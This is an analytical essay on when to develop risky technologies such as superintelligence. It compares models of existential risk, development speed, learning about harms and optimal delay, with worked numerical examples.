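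The fatal condition in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

He begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises their life expectancy when

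(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the promised gain. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The roulette analogy covers the danger of the act itself, which changing the date does not remove. The surgery analogy also covers the danger of waiting, the benefit of success and the chance that a better surgeon will come along. A patient may benefit from having surgery this month instead of next year, but not from a surgeon who rushes the operation. Bostrom devotes most of his paper to calculating how long the patient should wait, which is a separate question.

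The surgery comparison is flawed because it treats the people alive today as the patient. They will all die, but humanity can outlive them because new people are born. Suppose the danger of existential catastrophe from everything except AI is 0.1 percent a year, or about 4 percent over 40 years. By Bostrom's formula, an operation with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone would raise the life expectancy of people alive today, yet it would be terrible for humanity. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity would also die out eventually, but only after about 1,000 years on average, which leaves much more time to find a safer way to operate.

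Bostrom says openly that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a foreword to the forum version of the paper, he explains that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out for length and might never finish it. His 97 percent figure therefore applies to individual lifespans, and we can't use it to determine whether launching early makes existential catastrophe less likely.

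A calculation based on life expectancy also treats extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones points out that his own models treat a disaster certain to kill 10 percent of people as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each individual faces the same risk of dying. He notes that many people think extinction is worse and would therefore accept less risk. Bostrom's formula would likewise approve a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and gave the survivors a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

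Whether counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk depends on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk in Jones's models with γ above 1 gets closer to zero as society gives more weight to the future. Jones also considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, so the population eventually doubles. In that case, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, now and in the future, would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction. That planner must regard a world with twice as many people as twice as good, which is a controversial view.

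Surgeons also need the patient's consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a taxi ride with two close family members in which a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström writes that any sane passenger would refuse. The example shows why the driver has to ask, but it does little to show how much risk is worth taking, since five minutes is a trivial gain and the passengers are not already dying.

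In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out future generations, who matter to him and to many others, and that it measures people's well-being rather than their preferences. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. His main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent.

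Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation could help people decide, much as a surgeon's survival statistics help a patient. But the majority would still be accepting the risk on behalf of those who voted no and of future generations, who cannot vote.

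## When haste makes each step more dangerous

The six technologies in the earlier example each carried a 2 percent risk, whether society introduced them a year apart or ten years apart. If people make more mistakes in a hurry, the risk of each step rises with speed. Slowing down can then make catastrophe less likely even if society still takes every step.

### The speed exponent

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use one number, the speed exponent ζ (the Greek letter zeta), for how steeply danger rises with speed. In their model, the hazard rate from development is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed. A society moving at speed v spends 1/v as long at each level of technology, so its total step risk is proportional to

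v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ − 1)

Doubling the speed multiplies the total by 2^(ζ − 1):

| Speed exponent ζ | Hazard rate per year at double speed | Total step risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | falls by 29% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | rises by 41% |
| 2 | quadruples | doubles |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides include the example of a virology laboratory working at the frontier of its field. If the laboratory has to run 40 experiments and runs four a year, the work takes ten years. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk is about 1 percent. If the laboratory doubles its pace, it finishes in five years.

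If the danger comes from a stock of virus that could leak in any year, however many experiments are under way, ζ is 0. The yearly risk stays at 0.1 percent and the total falls to 0.5 percent. If each experiment has its own fixed chance of an accident, ζ is 1. The yearly risk doubles and the total stays at 1 percent. If the same safety officer has to watch twice as many experiments, and this makes each one twice as dangerous, ζ is 2. The yearly risk rises to 0.4 percent and the total rises to 2 percent.

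Researchers can learn little about ζ from the historical trend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology has long grown by roughly the same percentage each year, any rise in the hazard rate must mean that each percentage gain has been more dangerous than the last. To estimate ζ, researchers would need to compare similar steps taken at different speeds.

### The safest speed

Suppose a society has a fixed stretch of dangerous development ahead of it, followed by lasting safety. At today's speed, v = 1, state risk will add 0.2 to the cumulative hazard and step risk will add 0.05. If ζ is 2, the total at other speeds is

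H = 0.2/v + 0.05v

| Speed relative to today | State risk | Step risk | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 34.6% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 22.1% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.217 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 22.1% |

The safest speed is twice today's. Doubling today's speed removes 0.10 of state risk and adds 0.05 of step risk. Doubling it again removes only 0.05 of state risk and adds 0.10 of step risk.

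The example shows why the safest growth rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision is typically positive but may be finite. State risk, 0.2/v, grows without limit as speed approaches zero, and step risk, 0.05v, grows without limit as speed rises. The safest rate can be finite when the hazard rate is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", as quoted in 2PM, meaning that each equal increase in speed adds more to the yearly danger than the last. With a constant exponent, this condition holds when ζ is above 1. If ζ is 1 or less, the total risk keeps falling as speed rises, so there is no safest speed.

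Swapping the two numbers puts the safest speed below today's. If state risk is 0.05 and step risk is 0.2, total risk is still 0.25 at today's speed, but it falls to its minimum of 0.20 at half that speed. This example requires only two ordinary conditions, a ζ of 2 and more danger from steps than from waiting, whereas Web Smith wrote in 2PM that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions".

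More generally, if state risk is a and step risk is b at today's speed, going slightly faster lowers the total when

a > (ζ − 1) × b

In the original example, this holds for any ζ below 5, and in the swapped one only for ζ below 1.25. The safest speed is also sensitive to ζ. With the original numbers, it is four times today's speed if ζ is 1.5, but only about 1.3 times if ζ is 3. (Safety spending that rises with speed can make acceleration safer even when ζ is above 1.)

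### Why each step might become riskier, or not

Haste can cut into testing, especially when developers fear that a rival will finish first. Suppose each year of testing catches half of the dangerous flaws that remain in a new technology. After two years, a quarter of the flaws are left. If developers go twice as fast and test for one year, half are left, so the risk of the step doubles, a ζ of 2. If they double their speed again and test for six months, 71 percent are left, so the risk rises by only 41 percent, a ζ of 1.5. Cutting the tests to three months raises the risk by another 19 percent.

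In this example, haste adds the most danger to technologies that people would otherwise have tested thoroughly. Once there is no testing left to cut, going faster adds no further danger of this kind. A model with a constant ζ of 2 leaves out this limit, so it may overestimate the danger at very high speeds.

Experiments can also interact. Ten experiments under way at once form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If the danger comes from pairs, such as two modified viruses that might exchange genes, doubling the number of simultaneous experiments roughly quadruples the yearly risk, and ζ is about 2. This estimate assumes that the experiments end. If the products of two experiments stay in use, they will eventually interact at any speed, and a slower pace helps only if people use the extra time to make one of them safe.

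A slower society can learn from one step before it takes the next. Suppose two experiments rest on the same assumption, which has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, each experiment has an even chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise gives a clear warning. If scientists run the experiments one after the other, the total risk is 1 percent, because a warning from the first leads them to cancel the second. If they run both at once, the risk is 1.5 percent, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1.6. If the experiments gave no warning short of catastrophe, the risk would be the same either way.

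There are also reasons to think ζ is no higher than 1. Experiments may be independent, and busy teams may be as careful as idle ones. Jones's models assume a fixed risk for each step. So does *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan's model of an AI laboratory under safety regulation. In Gan's model, the danger of training a stronger system depends on how far its capabilities advance, not how fast, so extra time makes the next system safer only because the laboratory does safety research in the meantime.

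Li Gan counts safety knowledge separately, whereas the testing example above includes it in ζ. Either method can work, but a model would count the same advantage of slowing down twice if it used a ζ above 1 to represent lost research time and also added a separate benefit from research.

Experiments that run at the same time can share protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every relevant biological experiment by the same proportion, however many are under way. If two experiments run at once rather than one after the other, society has to pay for the monitoring for only half as long. There is no such saving on equipment that each laboratory needs for itself. Experiments can also share a source of danger. If two projects need the same stock of live virus, running them side by side halves the time for which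 anyone has to keep it, so ζ is below 1.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Going slowly makes the next step safer if people learn about its dangers as time passes, but it helps much less if they can learn only by using the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn only through the passage of time. They model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may prove harmful. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. If it does, half of the sectors then using the technology can't switch back and suffer continuing damage worth one to five times their output.

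Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 percent.

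Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement increases the potential damage. Faster improvement also puts a larger share of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology more quickly.

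In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a regulator could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on an assumption that favours waiting. In the model, a disaster becomes apparent at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, or might raise the risk. Half of the affected sectors in their model can also recover after a disaster, which would be impossible after human extinction.

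Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his main model, people discover a harm only through real use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning".

His model has two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 35 percent chance of also doing damage of 4 in each. Society values the second period at 90 percent of the first. Using the technology for one period loses 0.4 on average. But if everyone uses it, society finds out whether it is harmful and can withdraw it if it is. The 65 percent chance that it is safe makes the second period worth 0.585 on average. The expected total is about 0.19, so society should adopt the technology everywhere at once.

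If society can't withdraw the technology, the best choice under the same numbers is never to adopt it. When harm is somewhat less likely, the best choice may be to adopt it partly at first and expand if no harm appears. The advice therefore depends on whether people can reverse adoption and how they learn about harm.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that unless people are very worried, they should pause only if they can learn about the harms during the pause. Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, and says these harms have precedents. People can't wait for an existential catastrophe to reveal the danger and then change course. They could still learn from use if the technology did lesser damage first, so a small trial may be informative even when full adoption would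 be reckless.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back. It learns in both ways, from scaling up and from the passage of time, and some side effects appear only after the technology has been in use for long enough. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does if the technology is good or lose less if it is bad.

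Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best for society in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's in these ways. They prove that an adaptive speed limit does this by capping how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty. Since the firm is more willing than society to take risks with the technology, society has no reason to object when the firm chooses to be cautious.

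When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only rule that provides the same guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. The result still holds if people can make a harmful technology safe over time, a possibility that gives society another reason to wait.

The theorem doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. The regulator in the model wants the benefits of the technology and prefers them sooner, so it won't necessarily set the limit at the speed that minimizes existential risk. If the early evidence is reassuring, the limit might allow very fast development.

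### Evidence from drug reviews and spacecraft

No one can measure ζ for existential catastrophes directly, because none has happened. The closest evidence comes from work that people repeat many times under varying pressure.

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study of new drugs in the United States, where the regulator has deadlines for reviewing them. Between 1993 and 2004, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review. Drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely to be later withdrawn from the market, and two to seven times as likely to receive the strongest safety warning. The researchers checked other explanations for the pattern, but withdrawals are rare, so the threefold difference probably rests on a small number of drugs.

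This is good evidence that pressure can lead to mistakes, but weaker evidence about speed. A drug approved shortly before the deadline has spent longer under review than one approved months earlier. The danger may come from reviewers rushing at the end, so a long project with a hard deadline could be riskier than a short one without a deadline. We therefore can't use the study to set a value for ζ, which relates risk to the pace of development as a whole.

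Planetary space missions have to launch when the planets are in suitable positions, so their managers can't easily postpone them. The Aerospace Corporation (2008), an American research organisation, compared 10 such missions with 56 in Earth orbit. The planetary missions overran their schedules by an average of 3.9 percent, compared with 38.3 percent for the others.

| Outcome | Planetary missions | Earth-orbiting missions |
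|---|---|---|
| Success | 30% | 84% |
| Partial failure | 40% | 7% |
| Catastrophic failure | 30% | 9% |

The gap is large, but 30 percent of 10 missions is only three spacecraft. Reaching another planet is also harder than reaching Earth orbit, and the comparison doesn't separate that difficulty from the effect of a fixed launch date.

Engineers have also disagreed about NASA's own "faster, better, cheaper" policy, under which the agency built smaller and cheaper uncrewed spacecraft from 1992 to 1999. In 2000, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation presented a study highly critical of the policy. In *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, Smart, Fryer and Born (2001) responded that the study's conclusions differed from the experience of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. In *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects*, Dillon and Madsen (2015) note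 that many early missions met their goals at much lower cost than traditional ones. They ask whether opinion overreacted in turning against the approach after two Mars spacecraft failed in 1999.

A higher failure rate can be reasonable for spacecraft if it allows faster progress. Suppose an agency can build one large spacecraft with a 90 percent chance of success, or four small ones with an 80 percent chance each. The small ones would average 3.2 successes, compared with 0.9 for the large one. But if each failure could end civilisation, the average would be irrelevant, because all four missions would have to succeed. The chance of that is only 41 percent.

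Drug regulators and space agencies can also investigate a failure and correct their methods before the next attempt. Their failure rates therefore reflect lessons from earlier failures, which a society taking an unprecedented step would lack. But people who knew that everyone's life was at stake might resist a deadline more firmly than a drug reviewer does. The evidence makes it plausible that ζ is above 1 when haste reduces checking, but it doesn't show how far above 1 for a step that nobody can repeat.

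## When safety does not speed up with everything else

Faster progress can make a society less safe even if it causes no extra mistakes. If dangerous technologies arrive sooner but protection against them doesn't, people spend longer exposed to dangers they can't yet handle. The argument that faster progress shortens this exposure assumes that protection speeds up too.

### A counterexample

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the problem with a counterexample to their own result. The hazard rate in it is the product of two factors. One is the level of technology, (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a larger k means faster growth. The other is a protective factor, (1 + t)^(−2), which can stand for policies and safety tools that improve as time passes, whatever happens to technology. More advanced technology is always more dangerous, and the cumulative hazard is

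H = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2) dt = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k − 2) dt

This equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and it is infinite otherwise.

| k | Cumulative hazard | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

If t counts centuries, the hazard rate starts at about 1 percent a year.

When k is 0, technology stands still, which is the safest choice here because protection keeps improving after technology stops. When k is 1, the hazard rate is 1/(1 + t). People would see the world grow safer throughout their lives, but a catastrophe would still happen eventually.

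Doubling the speed of technology also does harm. Take k = 0.5 and let each factor run either at its original speed or twice as fast, so that a doubled factor reaches in 50 years what it would have reached in 100:

| | Cumulative hazard | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the original speed | 2 | 14% |
| Only technology twice as fast | 2.57 | 8% |
| Both twice as fast | 1 | 37% |
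| Only protection twice as fast | 0.81 | 44% |

If technology and safety both advance twice as fast, total risk halves, as the exposure argument predicts. If only technology advances twice as fast, society spends less time at each level of technology but has weaker protection when it gets there. The weaker protection raises risk by more than the shorter exposure reduces it.

In practice, technology itself provides some protection. Suppose that each doubling of the technology level doubles the hazard but also brings safety tools that remove 30 percent of it. Each doubling then multiplies the hazard by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so a more advanced society is in more danger at any given date, and acceleration still raises total risk. If the tools removed 60 percent, each doubling would multiply the hazard by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and acceleration would lower total risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model,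 a planner sets safety policy in response to technology, so protection does speed up with everything else.

### Which clock protection follows

Forethought's essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that institutions will lag behind technology as AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. In the essay's example, the century after 1925 is compressed in the same way. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

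If people had thought and talked ten times as fast too, the same events would have happened sooner. Since people can't do that, the essay also compares the situation to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Much official business also follows a timetable. Politicians serve terms of several years. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and even superintelligent advisers might not speed that up much. Human drug trials are slow because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. The essay claims only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up in a compressed century, not that such a century would be worse overall.

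The claim that safety lags behind faster research is more convincing for slow work, such as writing rules for one technology before the next replaces it. The missile crisis is weaker evidence, because faster research may bring crises closer together without necessarily making each one shorter.

Governments can do some of that work in advance. The essay suggests agreements on the use of space resources that would take effect only once an AI-driven explosion of progress has begun. Such an agreement might take years to negotiate, but once in place it would respond to progress immediately.

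Even technical protection can depend on institutions. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent the weapons from being used without a code. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that military resentment delayed their adoption for years, and that the military may have deliberately set codes to a row of zeros.

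Other protections can't be developed until the dangerous technology exists. Researchers can't study how an AI system misbehaves, for example, until they have that system or one like it. Delaying the technology then delays the protection too, so the extra years bring little safety. When Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety work to their model of speed limits, they leave out this possibility by assuming that a harmful technology never becomes easier to make safe as it scales up.

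People can prepare for quantum computers before they become dangerous. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, but cryptographers don't need one to design replacements. Sandberg reports that Google, the US National Security Agency and others are racing to get these in place before such a computer exists. Each year's delay in quantum computing gives them another year to finish.

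### Speeding up protection on purpose

In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that technological development can lower risk by bringing solutions sooner. But general acceleration also brings new dangers sooner. A more targeted approach is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandberg credits the concept to Bostrom but finds a forerunner in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand attack in order to make aggressive war impractical.

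The approach can work even if somebody will eventually invent every important technology, because the order of invention still matters. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, he argues, they would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed contact with the Americas.

A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, as permissive action links do, or limit the harm it causes, as seat belts do. It can also replace the dangerous technology, as solar panels can replace coal plants. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total shipped. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) also use low-emission energy as an example in *Differential technology development*. They say differential technology development requires people to foresee what a technology will do and influence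 when it arrives, and find that both are sometimes possible. But solar power is an easy case, because improving solar panels doesn't help anyone build a dirtier power plant.

### Vaccines and detection against engineered pathogens

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) illustrates how general acceleration could go wrong with a hypothetical philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more productive. The grants bring forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons. AI might have provided a defence, but companies develop it mostly outside those institutions, so the grants don't bring the defence forward.

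Suppose the discovery would have come in 15 years and the defence in 25, leaving ten dangerous years. If the grants bring only the discovery forward by three years, the dangerous period lasts 13 years. If they bring both forward by three years, it still lasts ten years but starts earlier. If all the relevant research goes twice as fast from now on, the discovery comes after 7.5 years and the defence after 12.5, so the dangerous period lasts five years.

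But a single defence against every engineered virus is unlikely. Suppose instead that scientists discover ten dangerous techniques, one a year. Each adds 0.1 percent a year to the hazard rate until researchers develop a countermeasure, which takes a year. The table shows what happens if the discoveries come every six months. Exposure is the number of years each technique goes without a countermeasure, added up over all ten.

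| | Exposure in years | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 10 | 0.010 |
| Discoveries and countermeasures both twice as fast | 5 | 0.005 |
| Only discoveries twice as fast, with a separate team for each technique | 10 | 0.010 |
| Only discoveries twice as fast, with one team taking them in turn | 32.5 | 0.0325 |

With separate teams, each technique goes a year without a countermeasure at either pace, so speed doesn't change the total, just as when each step carries a fixed risk. With a single team, the work piles up, and the last technique goes five and a half years without a countermeasure.

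*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI. New capabilities may reach users faster than people can assess them and respond, but safeguards fall further behind only if capability grows faster than control. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may hold a system back until more controls are ready.

Clancy gives some reasons to expect that researchers working on countermeasures would get more help as the danger grew. American funding for research on a disease roughly follows the number of deaths it causes. The institute responsible for infectious diseases received large budget increases in the 1980s in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. In 2020, researchers started more clinical trials for Covid-19 than one would expect even from its enormous potential death toll.

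Apart from the bioterrorism money, this help came only after people had begun to die. The forecasters Clancy cites think an engineered pandemic that humanity survives is much more likely than one it doesn't. A survivable one may well come first and serve as a warning, but a society that waits for that warning is relying on the first attack being survivable.

Clancy also argues that faster science favours defenders. Large organisations can afford new capabilities at once, while small groups must wait T years for them to become cheap. He assumes that only small groups use capabilities for attack, because most people don't want to cause mass death. If science adds a fraction g to the stock of capabilities each year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + g)^T. With a 20-year wait, increasing g from 2 to 4 percent raises this factor from 1.49 to 2.19, because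 more new capabilities appear during the years when only defenders have them.

This result depends on the wait staying the same when science speeds up. If faster progress also makes technology cheaper sooner and cuts the wait to ten years, the factor is 1.48 and the defenders gain nothing. Clancy does consider AI giving small groups immediate access to some new capabilities. If these groups get half of the new capabilities at once and still wait 20 years for the rest, the same acceleration raises the factor only from 1.20 to 1.37. More defensive capabilities also don't guarantee safety, since a single pathogen that none of them can stop could be enough for a catastrophe.

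A targeted programme would pay for measures that work against many pathogens, so it could begin before anyone knows which one is coming. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. Sandberg adds vaccines against whole classes of pathogen and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

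### Separating protection from danger

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could advance useful technology without advancing harmful technology too. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, he wrote that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a delay of several years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. In the earlier example, delaying the dangerous discovery from year 15 to year 20 would cut the exposure from ten years to five.

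People also misjudge what research will lead to. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg concedes that such predictions are often unreliable, especially for technologies with many uses, but points out that some are easy. Long before the first atomic bomb, physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. He therefore expects the approach to work best for protective technologies that act directly on a known danger.

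Protective work can also speed up the danger. For example, researchers have proposed vaccines that spread from animal to animal, but making them would require engineering contagious viruses, and the same skills could help somebody make a weapon. Sandberg suggests looking for a safer way to deliver the vaccine. Such a programme can still be worthwhile if it speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger. Suppose again that the danger would arrive in year 15 and the defence in year 25. A programme that brings the defence forward by five years and the danger by two cuts the exposure from ten years to seven. If it instead brings the danger forward by six years, the exposure rises to 11 years.

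Some defences are dangerous even without such side effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a truly effective missile shield, which would let a nuclear-armed state strike first without fear of retaliation. A rival that expected this might attack before the shield was ready.

Slowing dangerous technologies is usually harder than speeding up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that countries may not coordinate well enough to delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. One reckless group can undo everyone else's restraint, but Sandberg points out that a single funder can also pay for a protective technology that every other funder has overlooked. New funding also meets less resistance than a ban.

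Speeding up defence may still not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence if terrorists can obtain advanced AI, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. Partial success would still reduce the risk. If five kinds of weapon contribute equally to the hazard rate and defences eliminate the hazard from two, the cumulative hazard over any period falls by 40 percent. But if the danger from even one of the other three never declines, permanent survival remains impossible.

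## How long to wait for a safer attempt

Suppose a society is going to take one dangerous step, and every year of preparation makes that step safer while other dangers continue. If the society acts too early, it accepts risk that more preparation could have removed, but if it waits too long, it spends extra years exposed to dangers that a successful step might have ended.

In 2021, Damon Binder published a minimal model of this choice, which Bostrom lists among earlier work. Binder's main example is superintelligence, but the model applies equally to a risky attempt to cool the climate. In the model, people can take the risky step whenever they like. If it succeeds, humanity is safe for good, and if it fails, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to reach lasting safety, however long that takes.

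### When another year stops helping

Let P be the chance that the step ends in catastrophe, s the yearly rate at which preparation shrinks P, and m the background hazard, which is the yearly danger that continues while people wait. A year of waiting removes about sP of the risk from the step. It adds m of background risk, but this changes the outcome only if the step would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − P. Waiting therefore helps as long as

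sP > m(1 − P)

When P is small, 1 − P is close to 1. The society should then wait until another year of preparation removes no more risk than the year itself adds. If preparation shrinks the risk at a steady rate, it is Pe^(−st) after t years. Setting s × Pe^(−st) equal to m and solving for t gives the best delay:

t ≈ (1/s) × ln(sP/m)

If sP is already below m, the best delay is zero.

If the step risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. When m is 0.1 percent, that year adds only 0.1 points. The best delay is then 10 × ln 20, or about 30 years, by which time the step risk has fallen to 1 percent and another year would add as much risk as it removes. When m is 2.5 percent, the first year adds 2.5 points, more than it removes, so the best delay is zero.

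| Years of waiting | Step risk by then | Total risk if m is 0.1% | Total risk if m is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 8.3% | 27.9% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 4.6% | 41.0% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 53.2% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 4.3% | 63.3% |

With the lower background hazard, going ten years too early or too late costs less than one percentage point. Going at once costs 16.

The starting risk P affects how long the society should wait, but not the risk it should finally accept, which is roughly m/s. If P were 40 percent instead of 20, the best delay would be seven years longer, but the society would still make the attempt once the risk had fallen to about 1 percent.

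According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. This is a reasonable first guess, but it ignores how fast the AI risk would shrink. If P is 20 percent and preparation removes only a thousandth of it each year, a year of waiting removes 0.02 percentage points and adds almost 0.1. Waiting then increases total risk, even though AI is by far the largest danger of the next few decades.

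Binder also notes that different actors have different values of m. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its background hazard at 1 percent a year. With s at 10 percent, it would go ahead at a risk of about 9 percent, although the best level for humanity is 1 percent. He worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government would go ahead at once.

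On these numbers, though, the government would have launched within three years anyway, at a 9 percent risk, so the technique still helps. It does harm only if something, such as a treaty or a more careful rival, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

### The same rule with ordinary deaths

The difference between 30 years and zero explains much of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper that compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery. His background hazard is the ordinary mortality of people alive today, not extinction. Since they have about 40 years left on average, he sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch it drops to 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent, which he writes as m₁. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

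t = (1/s) × ln(P(m + s)/(m − m₁))

If m₁ were zero, this would be the exact solution of Binder's model. The two models therefore lead to very different recommended delays mainly because m includes different dangers in each.

Bostrom's best-known figure is that launching now beats never launching if the risk is below 97 percent. That threshold applies only when those are the two options. If people can wait while the risk falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately maximises life expectancy only when the risk is below about 19 percent. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is about 3 percent.

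The table gives the best delay for different starting risks. The figures are from Bostrom's table, except for 31.4 years, which comes from his formula. His table has 14.3 years there.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
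| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

An early attempt is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the starting risk is 80 percent and progress cuts it by only 0.1 percent a year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because far more people would die in the meantime than the extra safety would save. If progress cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, waiting is well worthwhile, but two years are enough to remove nearly all of it. The best delay is longest at rates in between, when each year of work removes enough risk to justify the wait but leaves much of it in place.

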